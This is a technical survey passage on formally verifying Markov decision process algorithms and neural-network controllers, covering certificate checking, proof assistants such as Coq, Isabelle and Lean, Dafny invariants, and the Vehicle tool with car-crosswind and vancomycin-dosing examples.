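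The researchers added certificates to Storm, a widely used tool for analysing Markov decision processes, and asked for upper and lower bounds that agreed to about one part in a million. With 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run, at least one of two methods correctly solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. One method computes with exact fractions, and producing certificates usually less than doubled its running time. The other is a form of value iteration in floating point, and producing certificates made it take about 1.5 to 4 times as long.

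Near the fixed point, a tiny rounding error can push one of the second method's estimates in the wrong direction and invalidate the certificate. The ordinary floating-point version produced many invalid certificates. Rounding lower estimates down and upper estimates up reduced their number, as did mixing each new estimate with the previous one. The exact check caught the invalid certificates that remained, and it also helped find programming errors during development.

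Processes with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute to certify, while those with more than 10 million usually timed out. A process with a state for every grid point of the ACAS Xu table would probably be too large for this implementation.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use a similar idea for discounted rewards. A fast, unverified program runs value iteration in floating point, and a verified program then performs the last iteration on its result with exact fractions. If this iteration barely changes the estimates, the stopping rule guarantees that the policy is close to optimal. Of 47 planning problems, verified value iteration with exact fractions solved 24 on its own, and the combination solved at least 37.

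Researchers have extended this approach to other problems. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers queries that combine several possibly conflicting goals. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a check for two-player discounted games. The certificate contains a strategy for each player and a narrow interval for each state's value under that strategy. The checker applies a Bellman-type operator once to the ends of the intervals and confirms that the results stay inside them. It then confirms that the two players' intervals overlap. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), a single certificate can describe many acceptable strategies, and rechecking it means testing a list of constraints.

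### Why the check needs the theorem

These results are a good reason to check answers one at a time, but someone still has to explain why passing the check means an answer is right.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar,Böhme and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. A program reports that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and supplies the numbers −1 and 1 as evidence. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 12 and 18, and that −1 · 12 + 1 · 18 = 6. It does only this arithmetic and examines no other divisor. The check works because any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides −1 · 12 + 1 · 18, and so cannot be larger than 6. The same argument is a theorem about every pair of numbers.

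Alkassar and colleagues call such a theorem the witness property: for every permitted input, if the evidence passes the check, the output is correct. They applied their method to programs for graph problems. After they annotated the checker's code, an automatic verifier based on the SMT solver Z3 proved that the code tests the right conditions. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL for the witness property, because that property generally involves mathematics that the automatic verifier does not handle conveniently.

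For an upper bound on discounted values, the witness property is:

For every finite Markov decision process, every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1 and every estimate v, if Bv ≤ v, then V* ≤ v.

The proof uses monotonicity to show that v ≥ Bv ≥ B(Bv) and so on, then uses the convergence of these estimates to V*. It therefore needs the same induction, limit and comparison with all policies as before. If Bv = v, both the upper and lower checks succeed, and together they give v = V*. So the statement that the Bellman equation identifies the optimal values is a special case of the result that justifies the checks. Checking each answer removes the need to verify the program that runs value iteration, but it still relies on the central part of the optimality theorem.

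For a single process, such as the two-state example, a solver can avoid part of this by solving the equations for "stay" and "go" and confirming that neither policy exceeds (18, 20). This proves that (18, 20) is optimal among stationary policies if the equations give the policies' true long-term values. Proving that they do requires reasoning about an infinite sum, and extending the result to policies that depend on the past requires induction over time.

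Engineers could also reasonably rely on a textbook for the basic, discounted version of the witness property, which mathematicians have known for decades. But the undiscounted example shows how a plausible check can accept a wrong answer, and a checker's code can be wrong too. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports such an error in LEDA, a library of graph programs whose developers thought its checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. One of them checks a matching, a set of a graph's edges in which no two share an endpoint. When researchers tried to verify this checker formally, they discovered that it never tested whether the edges belonged to the graph.

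This history also supports the engineer's objection. After LEDA's developers added checks to its programs, users found no error in any of the graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. The researchers estimated at the time that fully verifying the matching program would take one person several years. Even an unverified checker had removed most of the practical risk with a small fraction of that effort.

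Chatterjee and colleagues combined the two approaches. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates imply the claimed bounds for every finite process, and generated a checker from the verified definitions. The checker usually finishes within 30 seconds on processes with up to about a million states. The steps that translate a model into a process and read the certificate from a file are still unverified.

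*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verifies the whole algorithm except for the linear optimisation solver, and uses a verified checker for that solver's answers. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, verify the iterative program itself, including its rounding, so its results do not need separate certificates.

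A certificate is also available only after a successful run. Alkassar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prove that the original program will always produce an answer the checker accepts. If the check fails for a table that engineers compute once on the ground, they can take the time to correct the program and run it again. A robot that recalculates its policy while moving may not have that time. Its designers need to know in advance that the calculation will end with a good enough policy, which requires a theorem about the algorithm.

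## Proving value iteration in a proof assistant, and what it costs

CertRL, a library for the proof assistant Coq (now renamed Rocq), contains that kind of theorem about value iteration. Vajjha and colleagues published it in 2020 and knew of no earlier formal proof that value iteration converges. They use the argument based on contractions, fixed points and greedy policies. The new work was to state it so that Coq accepts it for every finite process at once.

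### One variable for the whole process

An SMT query has a separate variable or constant for each number in a process. In Coq, a single variable can stand for the whole process. Every object in Coq has a type, and users can define new types by listing what an object of that type must contain. In CertRL, a Markov decision process consists of:

- a nonempty finite type of states;
- for each state, a nonempty finite type of actions available there;
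- for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states;
- a reward for each state, action and next state.

A theorem about every process of this type holds whether the process has two states or 120 million. The type of actions depends on the state, so if a policy picks an unavailable action, Coq rejects it before anyone tries to prove anything about it. A distribution is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, together with a proof that the probabilities add up to 1.

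If the conditions in this definition contradicted each other, no process would satisfy them, and every theorem would be true but useless, as with a query whose limits are swapped. Vajjha and colleagues guard against this with a worked example. A turtle on a five-by-five grid chooses a direction, then moves that way with probability ¾ and the opposite way with probability ¼. It gains 1 point for a star, loses 10 for a red square, and gains 2 for the green square that ends the game. They wrote this game in Coq and proved that it fits the definition, so all the library's theorems apply to it.

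### Chaining random steps with the Giry monad

Textbooks usually look several steps ahead by multiplying a matrix of transition probabilities by itself. CertRL instead uses the Giry monad, which combines probability distributions with two operations. "Return" turns a single outcome into a distribution that gives it probability 1. "Bind" takes a distribution over present states and a rule for moving from each of them, and produces the distribution over next states.

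Suppose the turtle is in the fourth row, with free squares above and below, and chooses "up" twice. It can return to its starting square by going up and then slipping down, or by slipping down and then going up. The probability is

¾ · ¼ + ¼ · ¾ = ⅜.

Bind performs this sum over every possible intermediate state. Applying it k times gives the distribution after k steps, for any k and any number of states. CertRL can then define a policy's long-term value as the sum of the expected rewards at each step k, each discounted by γᵏ.

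CertRL's proof uses bind instead of matrices, so it does not need to establish several facts about matrices. But fast programs often use matrices, and anyone who wants to apply CertRL's theorems to such a program has to prove that its matrix operations give the same results as bind.

### Carrying a property to the limit

A proof about value iteration has to connect the estimates with their limit. The standard way to do this is an ε-δ argument, which shows that for every tolerance ε, the estimates eventually come within ε of the limit and stay there. Such arguments are routine on paper but tedious to write in a proof assistant.

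CertRL packages them into a rule called metric coinduction. Let F be a contraction and φ a property of estimates. The fixed point of F has the property φ if:

- some starting estimate has it;
- whenever an estimate v has it, F(v) has it too;
- φ is closed, which means that the limit of estimates with the property also has it.

The last condition is needed because a property can hold for every estimate but fail for the limit. In the two-state example, the estimate for s₁ starts at 0, and each step replaces y with 2 + 0.9y. If y is below 20, the new estimate is too, so every estimate is below 20. But the limit is exactly 20. The property "at most 20" is closed, so the rule correctly extends it to the limit.

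Contraction coinduction, the rule that compares policies with the fixed point, is the special case for the closed properties "at least v" and "at most v". It depends on Banach's fixed-point theorem, which other researchers had already formalised in Coq.

The simplification is clearest for policy improvement, the theorem that a policy chosen greedily from another policy's values is at least as good. A well-known textbook proof replaces the old policy's value with one reward plus a discounted future value, does the same to that future value, "and so on" until only the new policy is left. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) gives a Coq proof of about a dozen commands, which applies contraction coinduction and then compares the two policies over a single step.

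### Fifteen lines of Coq

The proof that the greedy policy is optimal takes 15 lines, including the statement. In the table, `ltv` means long-term value, V′ is the fixed point of the Bellman operator, and π′ is the greedy policy for V′.

| Line | Coq text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Lemma exists_fixpt_policy : forall init,` | Names the theorem and lets value iteration start from any estimate |
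| 2 | `let V' := fixpt(bellman_max_op) in` | Defines V′ |
| 3 | `let pi' := greedy init in` | Defines π′ |
| 4 | `ltv gamma pi' = V' init.` | States the claim that the value of π′ equals V′ |
| 5 | `Proof.` | Begins the proof |
| 6 | `intros init V' pi';` | Takes an arbitrary starting estimate |
| 7 | `eapply Rfct_le_antisym; split.` | Splits the equation into "at most V′" and "at least V′" |
| 8 | `eapply ltv_Rfct_le_fixpt.` | Proves "at most", using a lemma that no stationary policy exceeds V′ |
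| 9 | `rewrite (ltv_bellman_op_fixpt _ init).` | Begins "at least" by treating the value of π′ as the fixed point of that policy's own operator |
| 10 | `apply contraction_coinduction_Rfct_ge'.` | Applies contraction coinduction, which leaves three conditions to prove |
| 11 | `apply is_contraction_bellman_op.` | The operator is a contraction |
| 12 | `apply bellman_op_monotone_ge.` | The operator is monotone |
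| 13 | `unfold V', pi'.` | Writes out the definitions for the last condition |
| 14 | `now rewrite greedy_argmax_is_max.` | One step of π′ from V′ gives V′ again, because the greedy action attains the maximum |
| 15 | `Qed.` | Has Coq check the finished proof |

The proof contains no list of states and no tolerance. It is short because almost every line uses a lemma proved elsewhere in the library, and those lemmas contain the sums, limits and inductions. Vajjha and colleagues present the formal proof alongside an English proof that makes the same argument at nearly the same length.

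The Coq paper does not compare its work with SMT solvers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz make that comparison, and line 10 is a good example of what they mean. Coq checks that the coinduction rule applies, but a person had to decide to use it and to apply it to the operator of this particular policy.

### An endless process and a fixed number of steps

CertRL's theorem about endless processes covers only stationary policies, but its separate theorem about processes that stop after n steps allows the policy to change from one step to the next. The best value with n + 1 steps left is one Bellman update of the best value with n steps left. So if value iteration starts from zero, its nth estimate is exactly the best total reward obtainable in n steps.

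The difference affects the two-state example. With one or two steps left, the best action in s₀ is to stay, because leaving brings less reward in so few steps. The best action changes to go when three steps are left, so no stationary policy is optimal at every step. Vajjha and colleagues regard the finite theorem as closer to practice because real programs always stop.

### From a theorem to a program

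CertRL does not include a verified program that someone could run on a large process. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz produced both theorems and programs in Isabelle/HOL, in about 13,000 lines. Their work covers value iteration and three related algorithms that are faster or more direct. It also covers backward induction, the step-by-step method that the designers of the early ACAS X logic used.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also define the value of a policy differently. Like the standard textbook, they take the expected total reward over a probability distribution on complete, infinitely long histories. Vajjha and colleagues had avoided such histories because they considered them hard to work with and rarely needed. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz agree about the difficulty but argue that the definition is more natural. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent, then use the more convenient one in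 the rest of the work. The extra proof is worth the effort because readers have to judge the definition for themselves.

The work also exposed gaps in the textbook's treatment of Gauss–Seidel value iteration, one of the faster methods. This method uses each new estimate immediately instead of waiting for the next round. In the two-state example, updating s₁ first raises its estimate from 0 to 2, so the estimate for s₀ rises to 1.8 in the same round, rather than to 1. The textbook's convergence proof assumed without argument that a single policy attains the maximum in every state. The textbook also didn't prove that the policy returned at the end is close to optimal. To prove this, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to change the algorithm's last step so that it chooses the policy with a Gauss–Seidel update instead of an ordinary one.

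They produced executable code by stepwise refinement. They first proved the algorithm correct as a mathematical function, then replaced its sets and functions with arrays and search trees, proving at each stage that the results stayed the same. Isabelle then generated a Standard ML program. An unverified program reads the input file.

They tested the programs on 47 planning problems, allowing four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. They compared the programs with PRISM, an established tool written without such proofs.

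| Method | Solved with exact fractions | Solved with floating point | Solved by PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Gauss–Seidel value iteration | 19 | 41 | 35 |
| Policy iteration | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| Modified policy iteration | 27 | 42 | 35 |
| Backward induction, 50 steps | 27 | 40 | 42 |

The verified algorithms are therefore fast enough to compete with PRISM only when they use floating point, which the correctness theorem does not cover. PRISM is also a more general tool, which may put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Exact arithmetic is slow because the numerators and denominators of the fractions keep growing. The discount factor in these tests was 0.95, or 19/20, so a denominator can have about 130 digits after 100 steps.

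Needing a table entry for every state is a separate limit. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* avoids this for processes whose states are combinations of a few variables, such as a ring of computers that each either work or have failed. A ring of 19 computers has 524,288 states, but the algorithm never lists them. It approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, for instance one for each computer, and the verified program handled this ring in 92 seconds. The theorem is weaker because the values are approximate. If the weights settle and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimated values differ from the optimal ones by at most 18 times a measured error.

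### Exact numbers and the machine's numbers

These correctness theorems assume exact numbers, and programs that compute with exact fractions are slow. Kohlen and colleagues extended the proof to floating-point code for interval iteration, a version of value iteration that computes the probability of reaching a target. Interval iteration keeps a lower and an upper estimate for each state and updates both until they are close.

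Their program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, using instructions that modern processors provide. This works only if each operation on lower bounds gives a lower bound, and likewise for upper bounds. Multiplication can break this rule when numbers are negative. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but −2 times −2 is 4, which is not a lower bound for 1 times 1. The researchers therefore allow only numbers that are at least 0, which is enough for probabilities. With this restriction, they could prove the algorithm correct for real numbers and then switch to floating-point numbers without estimating the rounding error at each step.

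The verified code matched the speed of two unverified versions on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. This is a large improvement over using fractions, and it makes slowness a much weaker objection to verified software of this kind.

But the final theorem states only that the true probability lies between the two estimates, so a program that returned 0 and 1 for every state would satisfy it. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the estimates meet in exact arithmetic, but with rounding they might stop changing before they meet. The evidence that they still come close with rounding is experimental. In all 49 tests, they came within one millionth of each other.

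Some of the surrounding code is also unverified. The verified part runs inside an existing tool, which reads the model, simplifies it and converts its probabilities into floating-point numbers. If that code passes a malformed process to the verified part, the theorem does not apply to the result.

### Proofs about learning from samples

Value iteration requires every transition probability, whereas most machine learning algorithms work only from examples. Training programs use random samples to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Certigrad, which Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill published in 2017, comes with a Lean proof that, according to Vajjha and colleagues, shows these estimates are unbiased. Suppose the slope is 1 on one training example and 3 on another. A program that picks an example at random will estimate 1 or 3, but the average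 of the two is 2, the true slope of the average loss.

Such a theorem covers many possible models, unlike a query about one trained network. The theorem does not prove that training converges or that the resulting network performs well.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves convergence for two learning algorithms. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the long-term value q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

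q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of q(s′, b) − q(s, a)].

The step size α controls how far each new observation moves the estimate. If every estimate is 0, α is ½, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for staying, the estimate for staying rises to ½.

The theorem states that in a finite process, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The agent explores with a fixed policy.
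- Under that policy, it can get from any pair of state and action to any other, and it does not visit them in a rigid cycle.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between ⅔ and 1.

The two-state example fails the second condition because the agent can never return from s₁, so it stops learning about s₀. The lower limit of ⅔ comes from the method of proof, not from Q-learning. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that change how they explore as they learn, and Zhang expects that extending it to them would require major additions.

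Formal checking is useful in this field because some published convergence proofs have contained serious mistakes. Zhang's examples include a 2012 paper whose erratum indicates that a major result was wrong, and a textbook whose second edition repaired a large gap in the first.

### Where the effort goes

The projects report their size in different ways, and a line of Lean is not equivalent to a line of Isabelle, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

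| Project | What it proves | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | Five algorithms, with programs | About 13,000 lines |
| *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* | One approximate algorithm, with a program | About 20,000 lines |
| Zhang | Convergence of two learning algorithms | About 10,000 lines, three months part-time |

Much of this work lies outside the central mathematical idea. Two thirds of the lines for the approximate algorithm concern code generation. In Zhang's project, about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the total, go to proving a single equation that a mathematician would accept at a glance. The equation states that the expected update several steps ahead is a sum over the possible future states, weighted by their probabilities. The proof is long because Lean's library defines conditional expectation very generally, and that definition has to be connected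 to the simple sum.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had a similar experience. Isabelle's automatic tools filled in many routine steps, but often failed on infinite sums and integrals. The user has to prove that an infinite sum has a finite value before rearranging it, which takes more work when sums are nested.

The figures also leave out the libraries each project builds on. CertRL takes its real analysis from the Coq library Coquelicot. The Isabelle work depends on years of earlier formalisation of probability theory and Markov chains, and Zhang uses Mathlib, the main library for Lean. Vajjha puts Mathlib's growth between 2017 and 2022 at 676,000 lines.

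The usual convergence proofs for these learning algorithms use differential equations, which Mathlib barely covered. Zhang therefore chose a newer method, based on random quantities that tend to shrink on average.

### What AI changes

Zhang did not know Lean when he began the project. He used Gemini and ChatGPT to learn the language and find relevant lemmas in Mathlib, and they proved some small lemmas at the first attempt. In November 2025 he doubted that a language model could do the project with little human help. He thought models were mostly good at proving statements already written in Lean, and could not yet reliably translate a theorem from ordinary language or design a reusable framework. He cited the AI agent Gauss, which had completed a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem but relied on earlier human work and an 83-page plan written by humans.

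That assessment is a year old, and AI systems have improved quickly since. One could probably now write most of a library like CertRL, whose proofs closely follow a published paper, and the kernel would check its proofs just as it checks a human's. AI can therefore remove much of the specialist labour that a proof assistant requires and an automated solver does not.

The search for a proof is not guaranteed to succeed, because no program can settle every statement in a language as rich as Coq's or Lean's. If an agent stops after a week without a proof, the theorem may be false, or it may have a proof that the agent did not find. Unlike a solver's SAT answer, a failed attempt need not include a counterexample.

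People also still have to read the theorem. The examples above include an optimality theorem limited to stationary policies, a convergence theorem that excludes the two-state process, and a correctness theorem that useless bounds of 0 and 1 would satisfy. All three are correct, but a hurried reader could mistake each for a stronger result.

This task may become harder when nobody writes the proof by hand. The researchers working on approximate policy iteration noticed that the original description omitted a term from a definition, and that two parts of the algorithm could accidentally share variable names. They found these problems because they had to work through every step. Someone who receives a finished proof from an AI system won't learn of such problems unless the system reports them. Two of the precautions described above would help. One is to prove that a concrete case, such as the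 turtle's grid, satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The other is to define the important quantities in two independent ways and prove that they agree.

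## Letting people supply the induction and solvers the arithmetic

Many current methods divide a proof between a person and a solver. The person states a fact that carries over from each step to the next, and the solver checks the arithmetic of a single step. In the earlier proof about the vehicle and the wall, once someone had thought of the condition v ≤ d, two small queries proved safety for any number of steps.

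### Loop invariants in Dafny

Dafny builds this division into a programming language. Next to each loop, the user writes a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. The following loop, in slightly simplified notation, cuts an interval of width w into d equal slices and adds up their widths:

```
j := 0; total := 0;
while j < d
  invariant total == j * (w / d) && j <= d
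{
  total := total + w / d;
  j := j + 1;
}
```

To prove that the slices add up to w, Dafny has Z3 check three facts:

- Before the loop, total and j are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- If total = j · (w/d) before a pass, then total + w/d = (j + 1) · (w/d) after it.
- When the loop ends, j equals d, so total = d · (w/d) = w.

The number of queries does not depend on the number of slices, so the proof covers every positive d. Without the invariant, Z3 could not prove anything about the total, because Dafny encodes a loop for Z3 only through its invariants.

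The proof by Davis and colleagues about the network verifier VERAPAK is a much larger example. VERAPAK keeps a queue of boxes of inputs. If it cannot tell whether a box is safe, it cuts the box into smaller ones and returns them to the queue. For example, cutting each side of a 10-by-8 box into four gives 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. Davis and colleagues proved that:

- every piece lies inside the original box;
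- the volumes of the pieces add up to the volume of the original box;
- no two pieces overlap, except along their edges.

If the cutting step dropped a piece, the volumes would fall short, so VERAPAK cannot overlook a region in this way.

Proving that the process ends was harder, because with exact real numbers a box can be cut forever. On a computer, the smallest positive width in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the researchers used that minimum to limit how many more times each box could be cut. The proof then needs a quantity that falls with every cut. If a box with k cuts left counts as 17ᵏ, the total falls, because the 16 new boxes a cut may produce, with k − 1 cuts left each, together count for less than the box they replace. A plain sum of the remaining cuts can rise instead. For example, when one box with three cuts left becomes 16 boxes with two left each, the sum goes from 3 to 32.

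The theorem guarantees that VERAPAK stops, but not that it stops soon or settles the query. With five inputs, each with an initial range of width 1, the limit allows 745 successive halvings, far more than any computer could carry out for every piece.

### Where Z3 needed help

The core of the Dafny model is about 100 lines. Invariants, lemmas and bookkeeping bring it to about 400, and Z3 checks it all in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. Much of the additional text was needed because Z3 timed out or gave unstable results without it.

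Multiplying unknown real numbers caused some of the trouble. A proof could succeed and then fail after a change to unrelated code. Davis and colleagues added elementary lemmas, such as the fact that if a ≥ 0 and b ≤ c, then ab ≤ ac. Z3 proves this lemma immediately in isolation, but it could not reliably find it within a larger proof. The researchers also hid the formula for the slice boundaries from Z3 except where a lemma needed it.

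Z3 also timed out on the three nested loops of the cutting procedure. The researchers moved the innermost loop into a separate procedure, so that the rest of the proof could use its stated result. It was also difficult to prove that each piece lies inside some box from the previous round, because Z3 had to search for that box. They solved this by recording each piece's parent in a variable that exists only for the proof.

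So besides supplying the induction, the person had to know which arithmetic would be difficult for Z3 and rearrange the proof around it.

The theorems apply to the Dafny model, whereas VERAPAK is written in Python. The model also assumes that a sorting function from the numerical library NumPy works correctly. Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated inputs and found no violations of the properties they had proved, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the Python code matches the model.

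### Splitting a system proof in two

Loop invariants suit programs that people write. If part of the program is a trained network, nobody can annotate its individual nodes in a useful way, so researchers split the proof differently. Let N be the network. They look for a property ψ (psi) such that:

- N satisfies ψ;
- for every function f that satisfies ψ, the whole system is safe with f as its controller.

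A solver proves ψ(N), a query about a fixed network. A proof assistant handles the statement that, for every f satisfying ψ, the system is safe with f in control. This proof may need induction over time but does not involve any weights. Together, the two proofs show that the system is safe with N in control.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language and tool for connecting the two proofs. Its example, a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind, comes from *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990), which gave a machine-checked proof for a hand-written controller. The developers of Imandra later verified the same controller in their own system. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the hand-written controller with a neural network.

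Let p be the car's distance from the centre of the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. At each step,

w′ = w + g
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e
v′ = v + c(s′, s).

Here g is the change in the wind, at most 1 in either direction, and e is the sensor error, at most 0.25 in either direction. The controller c receives the new and previous sensor readings and returns a change in velocity. Everything starts at 0. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on the road when |p| ≤ 3.

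Suppose the new reading is x and the previous one was y. The car is about x away from the centre and moved by about x − y in the last step. A controller that cancels both would change the velocity by −x − (x − y), which is y − 2x. If the wind rises to 1 and stays there, and the sensor is exact, the car first drifts to 1. The controller then changes the velocity by −2, and the car returns to 0. After one more correction, its velocity is −1, which cancels the wind.

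The network does not have to match this formula exactly. The property ψ requires that whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error.

### Why the car stays on the road forever

The proof needs an invariant, because |p| ≤ 3 does not exclude a car at the edge of the road that is moving fast. One that works consists of three conditions:

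|p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2.

The sum p + v + w is the position the car will reach next if the wind does not change. All three conditions hold at the start. Suppose they hold before a step. The new position is

p′ = (p + v + w) + g,

so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3. The new reading is within 0.25 of p′. Both readings are therefore within 3.25 of the centre, and ψ applies. It means that c(s′, s) = s − 2s′ + d for some d with |d| < 1.25. Since v + w′ = p′ − p,

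p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (p′ − p) + s − 2s′ + d
= (s − p) − 2(s′ − p′) + d.

The size of this sum is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2, so all three conditions hold after the step too. By induction, the car stays on the road for every sequence of permitted gusts and sensor errors, however long.

These numbers are at the limit of what the argument allows. With a sensor error of up to e, the network must deviate by less than 2 − 3e for the argument to work. This bound is 1.25 when e = 0.25. When e = ⅔, the bound is 0, and no network can satisfy the condition.

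The theorem also guarantees only what ψ was designed to ensure. Boyer, Green and Moore went further and proved that their car returns to its course once the wind has been steady for four sampling intervals. This does not follow from ψ, because a network can satisfy ψ and still keep the car 1.2 units off centre forever, even with a steady wind and an exact sensor.

To prove ψ for the network, the solver Marabou searches the permitted range for a pair of readings that makes c(x, y) + 2x − y at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. The 2022 network had over 20,000 nodes, about a thousand times as many as the networks in earlier proofs of this kind. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged that the task was hardly challenging and the network far larger than necessary. The formula y − 2x would perform the task better. The experiment therefore supports the method of joining the proofs, but is weak evidence that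 difficult control problems will be as easy to verify.

A later paper on the tool, also called *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), deals with a practical obstacle that its researchers call the embedding gap. Networks usually receive scaled inputs. In this version of the car, the network receives z₁ = (x + 4)/8 and z₂ = (y + 4)/8 instead of x and y, so the solver has to check

|c + 16z₁ − 8z₂ − 4| < 1.25.

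An engineer who knows cars would struggle to tell whether this formula is right. In Vehicle, the engineer writes ψ in metres and describes the scaling, and the software generates the solver's queries and a file for the proof assistant.

### From a car to a drug dose

The 2022 version worked only with the proof assistant Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved in all four that the car stays safe forever. They also used Rocq to verify a harder example, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin.

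The device's network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it returns a dose. The concentration changes continuously between doses. A dose D, absorbed at rate a and eliminated at rate b in a blood volume V, contributes

D · a/(V(a − b)) · (e^(−bt) − e^(−at))

after time t. With the values in the published example (a = 4.5, b = 3.5 and V = 10), this contribution peaks after about 0.25 time units at 0.0415 times the dose. The concentration must never exceed 30. If it is now 20, a dose of 240 is safe, because its peak adds just under 10.

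In this example, ψ requires the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose to be at most 30. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Until the new dose, the concentration stays within the limit by the induction hypothesis. If doses are at least as far apart as the time to the peak, the drug from earlier doses only declines after the new dose, which never adds more than its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit at all times, including between doses.

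The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. It holds for any two different positive rates. Marabou checks the network for particular values of the rates, so a patient with different rates requires a new query but no new proof.

The model treats the body as a single compartment and assumes that the device knows the concentration exactly. In the printed files, the exported condition does not quite imply the ψ that the theorem needs. Near the limit, it requires only that the dose be positive and below 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose would raise the level to as much as 30.00004, which is a medically negligible increase.

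### Automatic tools with a time limit

Reachability tools need no separate proof about the system. They start from a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state the system could reach next, and repeat. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover. The calculation includes the motion of the car or aircraft, which a query about the network alone does not.

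*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four such tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Each property was limited to between 0.4 and 40 seconds of simulated time. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the properties.

| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
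| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, simplified the benchmarks by letting the network react continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

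The networks were small, with no more than a thousand nodes. The problem is difficult because each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess can grow as the steps repeat. In the docking example, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew too large to be useful.

One benchmark tests networks based on ACAS X in a complete encounter. An aircraft is descending toward an intruder about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove this for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration, the requirement holds only for the slowest descent. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so these violations are not near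 collisions. The original property also lets the pilot choose a different acceleration at each step, a case these calculations do not cover.

A reachability tool can conclude that the system stays safe forever if a computed set ever fits inside an earlier one. This never happens for the car in the crosswind. After n steps the wind speed can be anywhere from −n to n, and the car's velocity has to grow to compensate, so the set of possible states keeps expanding. The sum p + v + w remains bounded, but someone has to think of tracking it, and the induction needs the same insight.

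Another automatic approach is to train a second network to act as the invariant, then verify that it is one. The cersyve benchmark described earlier checks networks of this kind.

### How the result enters the proof assistant

The network's weights stay in an ONNX file, outside all four proof assistants. The proof refers to the network as a function with no definition, whose only assumed property is ψ. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred nodes.

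| Proof assistant | How ψ(N) enters |
|---|---|
| Agda | As a statement that Vehicle confirms by looking up the solver's result |
| Rocq | As an axiom |
| Isabelle/HOL | As an assumption that remains attached to the theorem |
| Imandra | As an axiom |

The Agda file shown in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* ends with a call to Vehicle, which checks a stored result rather than running the solver again. Vehicle also checks a fingerprint of the network file, so a result for an old network cannot pass as a result for a retrained one. Vehicle supports this check in Rocq too, but not yet in Isabelle or Imandra.

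If the solver is wrong and the network violates ψ, the proof assistant's logic remains consistent, because another function, y − 2x, satisfies ψ. The theorem about the car is still true of every controller that satisfies ψ, but it does not apply to the network in the car. If no function could satisfy ψ, the axiom in Rocq would make every statement provable.

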